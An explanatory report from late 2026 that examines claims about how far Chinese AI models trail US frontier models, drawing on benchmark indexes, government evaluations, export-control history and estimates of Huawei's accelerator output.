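# Chinese AI compute and the US lead: can frontier models be quickly replicated?

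## The claim and the background needed to judge it

A frontier model is an AI system whose general capability is at or near the best of its time. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have usually had the most capable models. Chinese companies are some way behind. They include big technology groups such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), and start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. All of these companies, American and Chinese, need accelerators, which are processors built for training and running AI models. The dominant supplier is the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted the sale of the best accelerators to China.

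The length of the American lead also matters to the debate over whether the AI industry should slow down. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety measures could catch up. President Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC13 Houston's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted the need for some guardrails but said that losing the edge over China would threaten national security.

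### The argument in premises

Written out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. China has, or will soon have, a large amount of AI computing power.
2. Older chips, in sufficient number, can train a frontier model.
3. A follower can therefore replicate a frontier model quickly, within months.
4. The American lead is therefore short.

Conclusion: the United States cannot afford to slow down.

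The premises of this argument can fail separately, although the "therefores" make it look as if everything depends on the first. China could own many chips and still lack the fast memory or the connections between chips that a large training run needs. Older chips could be good enough in principle, but their owners might need them for serving customers. A follower could also catch up quickly with fairly few chips by learning from the leader's published methods and model outputs. The lead would then be short, but not because of the number of chips in China, and a policy aimed at chips would address only part of the problem.

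"Short" is also ambiguous. It can refer to how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now (the backward-looking gap), or how long the follower will need to reach what the leader has now (the forward-looking gap, or lead time). The two are equal as long as the lag stays constant. If the lag is growing, a Chinese model that matches an American model from six months ago is more than six months away from matching today's best. Most public statements about the lead do not specify which gap they refer to.

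The last step also depends on premises about Chinese intentions and about what is at stake, which counting chips cannot establish. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose presenter favours slowing down if safety requires it, fairly presents the opposing argument that China will not slow down, so an American pause could leave an authoritarian government to build history's most powerful technology. Chinese leaders have in fact called both for faster AI development and for control of its risks, as The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* notes.

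Judging the argument therefore requires measuring the gap between today's models, counting the chips, checking what older chips can do, and working out what a follower can skip or copy. The last step is to convert a ratio of computing power into months.

### Who says the lead is short

The best-known statement came from Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia (NVIDIA announced his resignation in November 2026). On a podcast in September 2025, he said that China was "nanoseconds behind us". In the transcript published by The Singju Post, he is talking about industry, though people usually repeat the remark as one about AI models. He has just mocked the ideas that China could never build AI chips, that it cannot manufacture, and that it is two or three years behind. Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) recounts that in November 2025 he told the Financial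 Times that China was going to win the AI race, then issued a softer statement that repeated the "nanoseconds" remark. A week earlier, he had said "we are well ahead today".

Huang gave his most useful answer on 3 December 2025 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, when his host asked whether America was really losing. CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025) records him comparing the two countries at each layer of the industry. He said China had twice the energy and built data centres faster, but American chips were "generations ahead". Despite his well-known remark about nanoseconds, he said the United States was "call it, six months ahead" on frontier models. He said China led in open-source models, which anyone may download and adapt.

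Huang had an obvious commercial stake. He has said that Nvidia once held 95% of the Chinese market, and he has described China as a $50 billion opportunity. He proposed to meet the Chinese challenge by letting Nvidia compete there, so that Chinese developers would keep building with American technology. When the podcast's host raised the sceptic's view that he simply wanted to sell more chips, Huang replied that wanting the American industry to grow did not make him wrong. That is a fair reply, but his commercial stake means that his figures need checking against measurements.

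David Sacks, a technology investor, was the White House "AI czar" in 2025. In Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*, he said that since the launch of DeepSeek's model, the American lead in models was "maybe three to six months". He added that Nvidia was about two years ahead of Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was several years ahead of its Chinese counterpart, SMIC. The deeper one goes into the supply chain, he said, the larger the lead. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, reports that in June 2026 Sacks, no longer in that post, said the US was only six to nine months ahead and could lose its lead through overregulation.

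Sacks had used the shorter figure in 2025 to argue that overly strict export controls might backfire. He too has interests in AI. According to 80,000 Hours, the New York Times counted 449 companies with ties to AI among his investments at a time when he was helping to set the government's AI policy. Sacks's answer is that ethics officials had approved this.

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which competes directly with the Chinese companies. On 20 January 2026 he said that Chinese models were six months behind, according to PolitiFact's *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*. TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), summarising an interview from the same week, reports that he suggested China would close the gap in months rather than years. Only the second claim predicts that the gap will close, since a six-month lag could persist indefinitely. In the same interview Hassabis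 raised doubts about scientific breakthroughs from China and attributed their absence more to mindset than to talent or hardware, so Chinese companies could be very good at following without being about to lead.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, has no comparable product to sell. He told PolitiFact that a Chinese company will match the best new American model roughly six to 18 months after its release. The upper end of that range is three times the figure that Huang and Hassabis gave.

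Trump said on 13, 16 and 21 January 2026 that America was leading China by "a lot" or "a tremendous amount". PolitiFact rated the claim half true, because the experts it consulted put the lead in models at months. A president has a political interest in saying that his country is winning, just as an official who opposes regulation has one in saying that it may soon lose. Sacks thinks the lead is thin and Trump thinks it is large, yet both object to anything that might slow American companies. If the recommendation is the same for a large lead and a small one, it depends less on the size of the lead than it seems to, and more on the belief that the winner takes everything.

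### The DeepSeek episode

The argument owes much of its popularity to a single week in January 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up that few people outside the field had heard of, released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. R1 rivalled the best American models, and DeepSeek let anyone download it for free. What caught the public's attention was the price. Word spread that DeepSeek had trained it for about $6 million, while American companies, as 80,000 Hours puts it, were spending tens of millions. (The figure covered the final training run of V3, the base model underneath R1, and left out the experiments before it.)

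DeepSeek's app rose to the top of the download charts, and Marc Andreessen, a prominent venture capitalist, called the company's model AI's Sputnik moment. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, the largest one-day loss for any company in US stock market history. Investors reasoned that if a good model needed so few chips, the world might need fewer chips than they had assumed when pricing Nvidia's shares.

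People in Washington drew opposite lessons. Huang and many others concluded that export controls had failed, since a Chinese company had kept up despite them. Gregory Allen of CSIS told Fox Business that without the controls, the largest AI supercomputers would very likely already be in China, running on American technology. Both can be right, because Huang's argument is about the quality of a model and Allen's is about the quantity of computing power. Some states banned DeepSeek from government devices. The administration later titled its AI plan "Winning the Race", and by the summer it was letting Nvidia sell some chips to China again.

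R1 made the argument persuasive because a Chinese company under export controls had built a model close to the frontier on a small budget, which seemed to confirm every premise at once. But one release shows only that a follower came close once, at one date. It doesn't show what matching the leader's next model will cost, or how much DeepSeek relied on chips it already had and on earlier work by others. The evidence since then is mixed. Almost two years after R1, 80,000 Hours called the people who said that China had caught up "half right", with Chinese models still about six months behind. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. By mid-September, The Korea Times reports, it was ninth, behind newer American models.

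### What the chips do

A language model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. To run it, a computer multiplies its input by those numbers and adds up the results, billions of times over. An accelerator does many thousands of these calculations at once, compared with a few on an ordinary processor. It has stacks of very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), next to the processor to supply the parameters quickly enough.

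One addition or multiplication of this kind is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP measure an amount of calculation and FLOP/s, or operations per second, measure its rate, like litres and litres per second. Careless writers often confuse the two. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, has a peak of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision common in training. To add up different types of chip, analysts divide their total FLOP/s by that of one H100 and give the result in H100-equivalents.

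Companies use accelerators for three kinds of work. In pre-training, the model reads a vast body of text and learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. A standard approximation for the calculation this takes is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total in FLOP, N the number of parameters that take part in processing each token, and D the number of tokens. The 6 comes from two FLOP per parameter to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards.

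Training a hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text takes 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A cluster of 20,000 H100s has a peak of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but real runs turn only part of that peak into useful work, a share called utilization. At 40% utilization, the run takes three million seconds, or about five weeks. Nvidia's older A100 is about a third as fast, so some 60,000 of them would finish in about the same time. This arithmetic is correct, and it is the basis for the premise that older chips suffice. Whether the premise holds in practice depends on factors the calculation omits, such as electricity, breakdowns, and the links over which the chips must continually exchange results.

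Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pre-training. The model attempts tasks, such as maths or programming problems, and a grader scores the attempts. Training then adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which may run to many thousands of tokens each. Groups of chips can produce them with little communication between groups, so RL depends less than pre-training on one tightly connected cluster.

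Inference means running a finished model for its users. Each answer takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, which is little compared with a training run, but the total keeps growing as long as people use the model. Memory speed often limits inference more than processor speed does, and the same is true of generating attempts during RL. A chip with good FLOP/s but poor memory can therefore perform badly at both.

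All three kinds of work, and the experiments that precede any big run, use the same stock of chips. A country's total in H100-equivalents is therefore an upper limit on what its companies could put into training, and the amount they actually put in is usually far lower. A single company has only its own share of the total, and it needs some of that share to serve customers.

### US export controls, 2022 to 2026

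American policy on what China may buy has changed direction several times. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules.

- October 2022: BIS restricts exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making such chips.
- October 2023: BIS also bars exports of advanced chips to third countries if they are for an entity with headquarters in China or Macau, a step that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes.
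- December 2024: the United States bans sales of high-bandwidth memory to China.
- January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips.
- April 2025: the Trump administration blocks the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to fit the earlier limits.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) recalls.
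- July 2025: the Commerce Department lets Nvidia sell China a less advanced chip again; a 15% levy on the sales follows.
- January 2026: Washington permits sales of the much stronger H200, with a 25% tariff and a cap at half the volume that Nvidia sells to American customers. Beijing tells its AI companies to hold off buying.
- November 2026: BIS extends the controls to renting.

The last step closes a long-standing gap. A Chinese company could not lawfully buy the best chips, but it could apparently rent time on them in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS (2026) presents the new rule as aligning remote access with existing limits on physical shipments. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence for chips bound for any data centre, anywhere, that gives a Chinese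 company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 H100s, far fewer than the 20,000 in the example above. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with an exception for American companies.

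BIS maintains that its 2023 rule already forbade such rentals, a reading that National Law Review's lawyers openly find amusing. Nobody outside the government can yet know how strictly BIS will enforce the new rule or how many licences it will grant. Every statement about the lead quoted above was made before November 2026, while Chinese companies could still rent the best American chips abroad.

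## Measuring how far Chinese models trail

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis put Chinese models six months behind. He was describing the backward-looking gap, which is the time since American models were at the same level. Matt Sheehan's estimate of six to 18 months is for the forward-looking gap, the time from an American model's release until a Chinese model matches it. The two gaps can differ widely on the same day, so both estimates could be right.

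A few real scores show how. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives each model a score for general capability. These are from the version of May 2026:

| Model | Company | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI (US) | 16 April 2025 | 147.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba (China) | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai (China) | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 |

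On 7 August 2025, the day GPT-5 came out, the best Chinese model was Qwen3. American models had passed its level on 16 April with o3, so the backward-looking gap was a little under four months. But no Chinese model matched GPT-5 until 7 April 2026, so the forward-looking gap was eight months. The August figure was correct, but anyone who used it to predict a Chinese equivalent of GPT-5 by Christmas would have been wrong.

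Nearly everyone reports the backward-looking gap, because it needs only past scores. The forward-looking gap is a forecast until the follower reaches the leader's current level. The argument over slowing down depends on the forward-looking gap, because it is about how soon China could have what American companies have today.

### How Epoch AI matches models

No single test can compare models from 2023 with models from 2026. If it is easy enough for the old ones, the new ones all get full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many tests, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works. Each model has one unknown number, its capability. Each test has two: a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a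 slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. In symbols,

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A computer then looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores at once. A model doesn't have to take every test, and a test that everyone passes has little influence on the ranking at the top.

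Epoch AI converts scores to months by taking the best Chinese model on each day and finding how long ago the leading American model last scored at or below that level. Two models within one point of each other count as equal. From 2023 to December 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The 14-month gap was in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

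The average gap is more reliable than the gap on any one day, because each model's score is uncertain. Epoch gave GPT-5.2 a score of 152.0, with a confidence interval from 148.8 to 157.2. OpenAI gains about 14 points a year by scaling01's estimate, so that interval spans about seven months of progress.

Scores also shift when Epoch updates the index, even when the models stay the same. In the version that ends in December 2025, the best Chinese model on 1 December had 145.3 and o3 had 146.8. They were more than a point apart, so the gap was measured from o3's release and came to seven and a half months. In the May 2026 version, DeepSeek-V3.2 has 146.5 and o3 has 147.3, which makes them equal under the one-point rule. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, also counts as equal, but only by 0.03 points. The gap for the same day is therefore measured from the release of GPT-5, the next American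 model up, and comes to under four months.

### Four months, eight months or closed

Epoch AI also found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, while a closed model stays on its owner's computers. Epoch had earlier put this lag at three months. People often use the figure to measure China's lag, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the most advanced American models are closed. But it covers a few months of 2026, whereas Epoch's seven-month average for Chinese models goes back to 2023 and includes the long wait for a Chinese model to match GPT-4. Epoch also expresses the four-month lag as eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a gain that took OpenAI eight and a half months.

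The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), one of two government bodies that run their own tests, measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared two Chinese models with older closed ones. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In long simulated attacks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI had found lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap on cyber tasks had narrowed. UK AISI warned against drawing any inference about other capabilities, and said the result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that two American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

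The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests more broadly. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyber tasks, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It put the model about eight months behind, with performance much like GPT-5's. CAISI's scores use a simpler form of item response theory, in which every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 14. GPT-5.5 would therefore solve 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance.

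CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks alone, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls, so its figures deserve the same scrutiny as Huang's. But CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, ran DeepSeek's model on its own servers and reproduced one of the company's published scores to check the set-up. UK AISI also found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on UK AISI's own short cyber tasks.

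At the other extreme, Stanford University's AI Index said in 2026 that the gap had "effectively closed". The claim rests on a difference of 2.7% in user preference. In such rankings, people see two answers from unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes produce ratings like those of chess players. If one model is rated 1,500 and another 1,460, the difference is 2.7%, and users will prefer the stronger model's answer about 56% of the time. The percentage means little, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink the difference to 1.6% without changing any votes.

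User votes are useful to a company that sells a chatbot because they measure what its customers prefer, and near parity in votes means the models are nearly equal in that respect. But most people ask chatbots things that several models answer well, so their votes depend on style and are weak evidence of which model could carry out a week of programming unaided. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, likewise put the performance gap in October at around 3 percent, "the lowest on record", but a percentage of that kind can't be converted into months or years.

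| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American model, general capability | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed model since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five domains | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall and on cyber tasks | About 6 months; about 4 on cyber |
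| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Stanford AI Index, 2026 | User preference | 2.7%, no figure in months |

Most of these figures are compatible. One Chinese model can be eight months behind across five domains in April while another is four months behind on cyber tasks in June, and users may hardly notice either gap. Only Stanford's conclusion is hard to reconcile with the rest, because it is a claim about capability based on votes.

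### What distorts the figures

Companies know which tests the public watches, so they can train a model on similar tasks or choose to publish the tests on which it does well. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old, while CAISI found that it matched models that were eight months old. CAISI's use of private tests helps explain the difference. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, DeepSeek's model scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 60%.

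American companies also tend to report higher scores for their models than independent testers do. SPAR (2026), an AI safety research programme, compared 194 self-reported scores with independent ones and found that the self-reported scores were five percentage points higher on average. The difference between American and Chinese companies was not statistically significant, so comparing their self-reported scores on the same tests may be fairly sound. Comparisons are less reliable when a company picks the tests, or when one score is self-reported and the other is independent.

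Tests also stop distinguishing the best models once scores approach the maximum. On SMT 2025, a set of high-school competition problems, GLM-5.2 got 97.8% and GPT-5.5 got 98.7%. Mythos Preview, which beat GLM-5.2 by almost 40 points on PortBench, got 95.0%. An average that includes several such tests will understate the differences between models. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for its maths tests, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it, a larger difference than the gap between GLM-5.2 and either American model on SMT 2025.

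Because models' skills are uneven, their overall lag depends on how the evaluator weights each skill. CAISI gives its five domains equal weight. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro had three mathematics tests but only one for abstract reasoning, so that single test counted as much as the three together. DeepSeek scored 46% on the abstract reasoning test, one of its worst results, against 79% for GPT-5.5. An evaluator who gave most weight to mathematics and science would have reported a much shorter lag from the same results. SPAR found that the measured gap varies almost fivefold with the choice of metric.

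The backward-looking gap also depends on when it is measured. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so the gap grows by a day each day and falls suddenly when a new Chinese model comes out. It is therefore smallest just after a Chinese release, which is also when journalists write about it. This may help to explain why people keep hearing that China is catching up even though, as Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, evaluations over the past year have kept finding Chinese models behind. CAISI's tests fit her description. CAISI (2025) found in November 2025 that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model yet but still behind the American leaders, and CAISI reached the same verdict on DeepSeek V4 Pro the following spring. Fitting a trend line through many releases smooths out the jumps, but it can also hide a real change of pace.

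The distortions so far mostly make the American lead look too small or too erratic. Unreleased models bias it downward, because Epoch dates a model by its public release, and its maker may have had it for months by then. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, but only for selected organisations. Claude Fable 5, with almost the same estimated capability, went on general release on 9 June. Counting only general releases would date that level of capability three and a half months too late.

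An analyst writing in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds about two months to the American lead for this reason, which would raise Epoch's average from seven months to nine. The two months are a personal estimate. The adjustment should reflect the difference between the two countries' delays, since Chinese companies also take some time to release a finished model. The analyst cites evidence that they tend to rush their models out, which would keep their delay short. Adding to the American lead therefore seems right, though nobody outside the companies can check how much to add.

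### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. Moonshot reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests, OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. K3 also ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index and first in a ranking of web pages built by AI models.

In the week of K3's release, the analyst scaling01 measured the gap in several ways and got figures from just over one month to 11 months. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On the ECI, its provisional score of 155.5 fell between those of two OpenAI models from February and March 2026, which made the backward-looking gap 4.4 to 5.3 months. For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 projected when Chinese models would match Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161. The trend in the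 best Chinese models would reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Moonshot's own, steeper trend would reach it in late December, after about eight and a half months.

The two indexes disagree because they emphasize different skills. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which scaling01 regards as a measure of everyday usefulness. Similarly, 24 of Moonshot's 35 tests covered vision or agent tasks, and none covered cyberattacks, biology or very long documents. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, K3 still scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

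The ECI figures also have weaknesses. Scaling01 calculated K3's score from a handful of early results and derived Mythos Preview's from a separate scale that Anthropic uses. The 11-month forecast assumes that the Chinese trend stays linear and treats Mythos Preview's estimated score as exact. Its 90% range, about nine to 14 months, accounts only for scatter around the Chinese trend line. I would not rely on the second digit of any of these numbers.

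Government testers found a wider gap on cyber tasks. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, K3 scored 32%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. The most serious result on the test is running code of the attacker's choice, which K3 never achieved in 41 attempts and the American models achieved in 20 of 41 on average.

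K3 was still a clear advance on GLM-5.2, which was only a month older and had reached step 11 on the same network. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Only four publicly available closed models had done so in earlier tests.

Scaling01 suggested in July that Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back finished models, and that nobody would be talking about China catching up if they had released them. The fall of Moonshot's K3 from third place to ninth by mid-September fits that explanation. If it is correct, K3 ranked third partly because the American labs had not yet released those models.

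### The standing in late 2026

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and also trailed OpenAI, Google and Meta. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks, adding tests on which Chinese models do less well, such as one for how often a model makes things up. Some of the 18-point difference therefore comes from the new method, and comparing July's scores with November's doesn't show how fast the gap has grown.

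Estimates of the lag in months have changed less. In September, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind. Tom's Hardware reports that Epoch later found a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, close to Epoch's average since 2023. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to nine months as American companies make their models harder to copy and the US government restricts chip rentals. The new rental rule came too late to have had much influence on the models in the November ranking.

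A reasonable estimate of the backward-looking lag in late 2026 is about six months, or perhaps eight with unreleased models included. Huang's "six months" describes that gap well. The gap narrowed on cyber tasks between 2025 and mid-2026, but on general capability it was about as long in the autumn of 2026 as its average over the previous three years, so there is less evidence that it is about to vanish. An early test of the forward-looking gap will be Scaling01's forecast that, if Moonshot and Z.ai stay on their own trends, one of them should match Mythos Preview around the end of December 2026, almost nine months after Anthropic announced it.

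## Counting the accelerators China makes

China's computing power comes partly from foreign chips and partly from chips that Chinese companies make. The domestic chips matter most for the years ahead, because China would keep getting them even if Washington perfectly enforced every rule on sales and rentals. Huawei supplies about half of them. It designs the Ascend accelerators, and SMIC manufactures their processors. Published figures for Huawei's output in 2026 range from 250,000 to 1.6 million, but they measure different things, and several are plans.

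### From wafers to finished chips

A chip begins on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. The factory prints the same circuit on it many times over, then cuts it into rectangles called dies. Some dies don't work, and the share that do is the yield. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, needs two good dies, while the older 910B needs one. The number of chips that a factory's dies allow is therefore

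chips from dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

Each chip also needs several stacks of fast memory (HBM), which come from a different factory:

chips from memory = HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip

Output can't exceed the smaller of these two numbers, because a processor is useless without its memory.

For a worked example, take a Morgan Stanley forecast for 2025, which Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* picked up from social media. It gave SMIC 7,000 wafers a month, mostly for Ascend chips, and a yield of 30% by the end of the year. Epoch AI puts each of the 910C's two dies at about 665 square millimetres. A wafer has the area of 106 such dies, but rectangles waste silicon at the edge of a round disc. A standard approximation is

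dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

where d is the diameter of the wafer and A the area of the die. It gives about 80. A year's 84,000 wafers then hold 6.7 million dies, of which two million work, enough for one million 910Cs.

In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected China's main memory maker, CXMT, to produce about two million HBM stacks in 2026. A 910C takes eight stacks of the common 16-gigabyte size, so two million are enough for 250,000 chips. Memory therefore limits production to a quarter of what the dies would allow.

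The table shows the same calculation for other yields, first with those two million stacks and then with 13 million, the number Chinese companies had obtained from abroad by 2025.

| Yield | Chips the dies allow | Output with 2 million stacks | Output with 13 million stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 670,000 | 250,000 | 670,000 |
| 30% | 1.0 million | 250,000 | 1.0 million |
| 50% | 1.7 million | 250,000 | 1.6 million |
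| 90% | 3.0 million | 250,000 | 1.6 million |

With two million memory stacks, Huawei gets 250,000 chips whether SMIC's yield is low or high, and only more memory would raise that number. With a full stockpile, yield limits output until it reaches about 48%, after which memory is the limit again. The number of wafers used for accelerators is also partly a choice. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's total capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. SMIC used most of that capacity for other products, such as phone processors, which are smaller and more profitable to make.

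The calculation leaves out packaging failures and manufacturing time, both of which lower the result. Epoch AI assumes that one chip in five fails when the maker assembles dies and memory into a package, which would reduce the million to 800,000. According to JP Morgan estimates reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, SMIC needs about eight months to turn a wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with three months at TSMC for similar chips. Wafers that SMIC starts after April become chips the following year, so a fast-growing factory will deliver less in any year than its capacity suggests.

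### Printing circuits without the best machines

Chip factories print circuits with light, and shorter wavelengths print finer circuits. The best machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The US and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019, 80,000 Hours notes. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines, some of which ASML may still sell to China. Their wavelength is too long to print the smallest features in one pass, so SMIC prints a layer in several passes. People in the industry call this way of getting more out of old equipment "carving flowers", according to World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting.

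Every extra pass takes up machine time and is another chance to spoil a die. The resulting features are also coarser. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's newest process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. SMIC therefore needs about twice as much silicon for the same circuit and has to discard more of it.

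How much more is uncertain. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put SMIC's yield below 50% at 7 nanometres, against 90% at TSMC. ("7 nanometres" is the name of a generation of chipmaking rather than a measurement.) Morgan Stanley's 30% is lower still, but the two figures may not contradict each other, because yield depends heavily on the size of the die. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, and a large die is more likely to catch one. In the simplest model,

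yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area)

In an example from Epoch AI, a phone chip of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, the yield would be 35% for a die of 400 square millimetres, 18% for each of the 910C's two large dies, and 12% for a die of 800 square millimetres.

Huawei chose that last size for its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, which has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. In this example, a wafer gives about seven 910Cs or about 25 Ascend 950s. The 70% is an assumption, but smaller dies would have the advantage at any similar defect rate. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made the change to improve yield. The change lowered the performance of each chip, from about three-quarters of an H100 for the 910C to half for the 950, but a wafer of 950s still provides more than twice as much computing power as a wafer of 910Cs. Because each 950 is less powerful,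 the number of chips will rise faster than total computing power as Huawei switches to it.

Some specialists doubted that SMIC's new N+3 process was good enough for AI chips. TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study how they were made, found a phone processor made with N+3. Its *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) accepted that the process worked for phones but argued that yields would be too low for the large dies used in data centres. Huawei is using N+3 anyway, according to Tom's Hardware. The 950's smaller dies partly address the concern about yields, and deliveries of the chip will show how much they help.

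### Memory and the stockpile of 2024

An HBM stack is several memory dies placed on top of one another and joined by dense vertical connections. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply Nvidia with HBM. China's CXMT has long made ordinary memory but is new to HBM. In January 2026, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* described the Chinese makers as still at an early stage of verification. Mujtaba reports in *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that CXMT postponed HBM3, a generation that Huawei needs for its better chips, to the second half of 2026.

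Until the end of 2024, Chinese companies could buy HBM abroad. The media had discussed a US ban for months before the government announced it on 2 December, with full compliance required by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent seven million stacks to China between the announcement and enforcement. They put the total from all suppliers at 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

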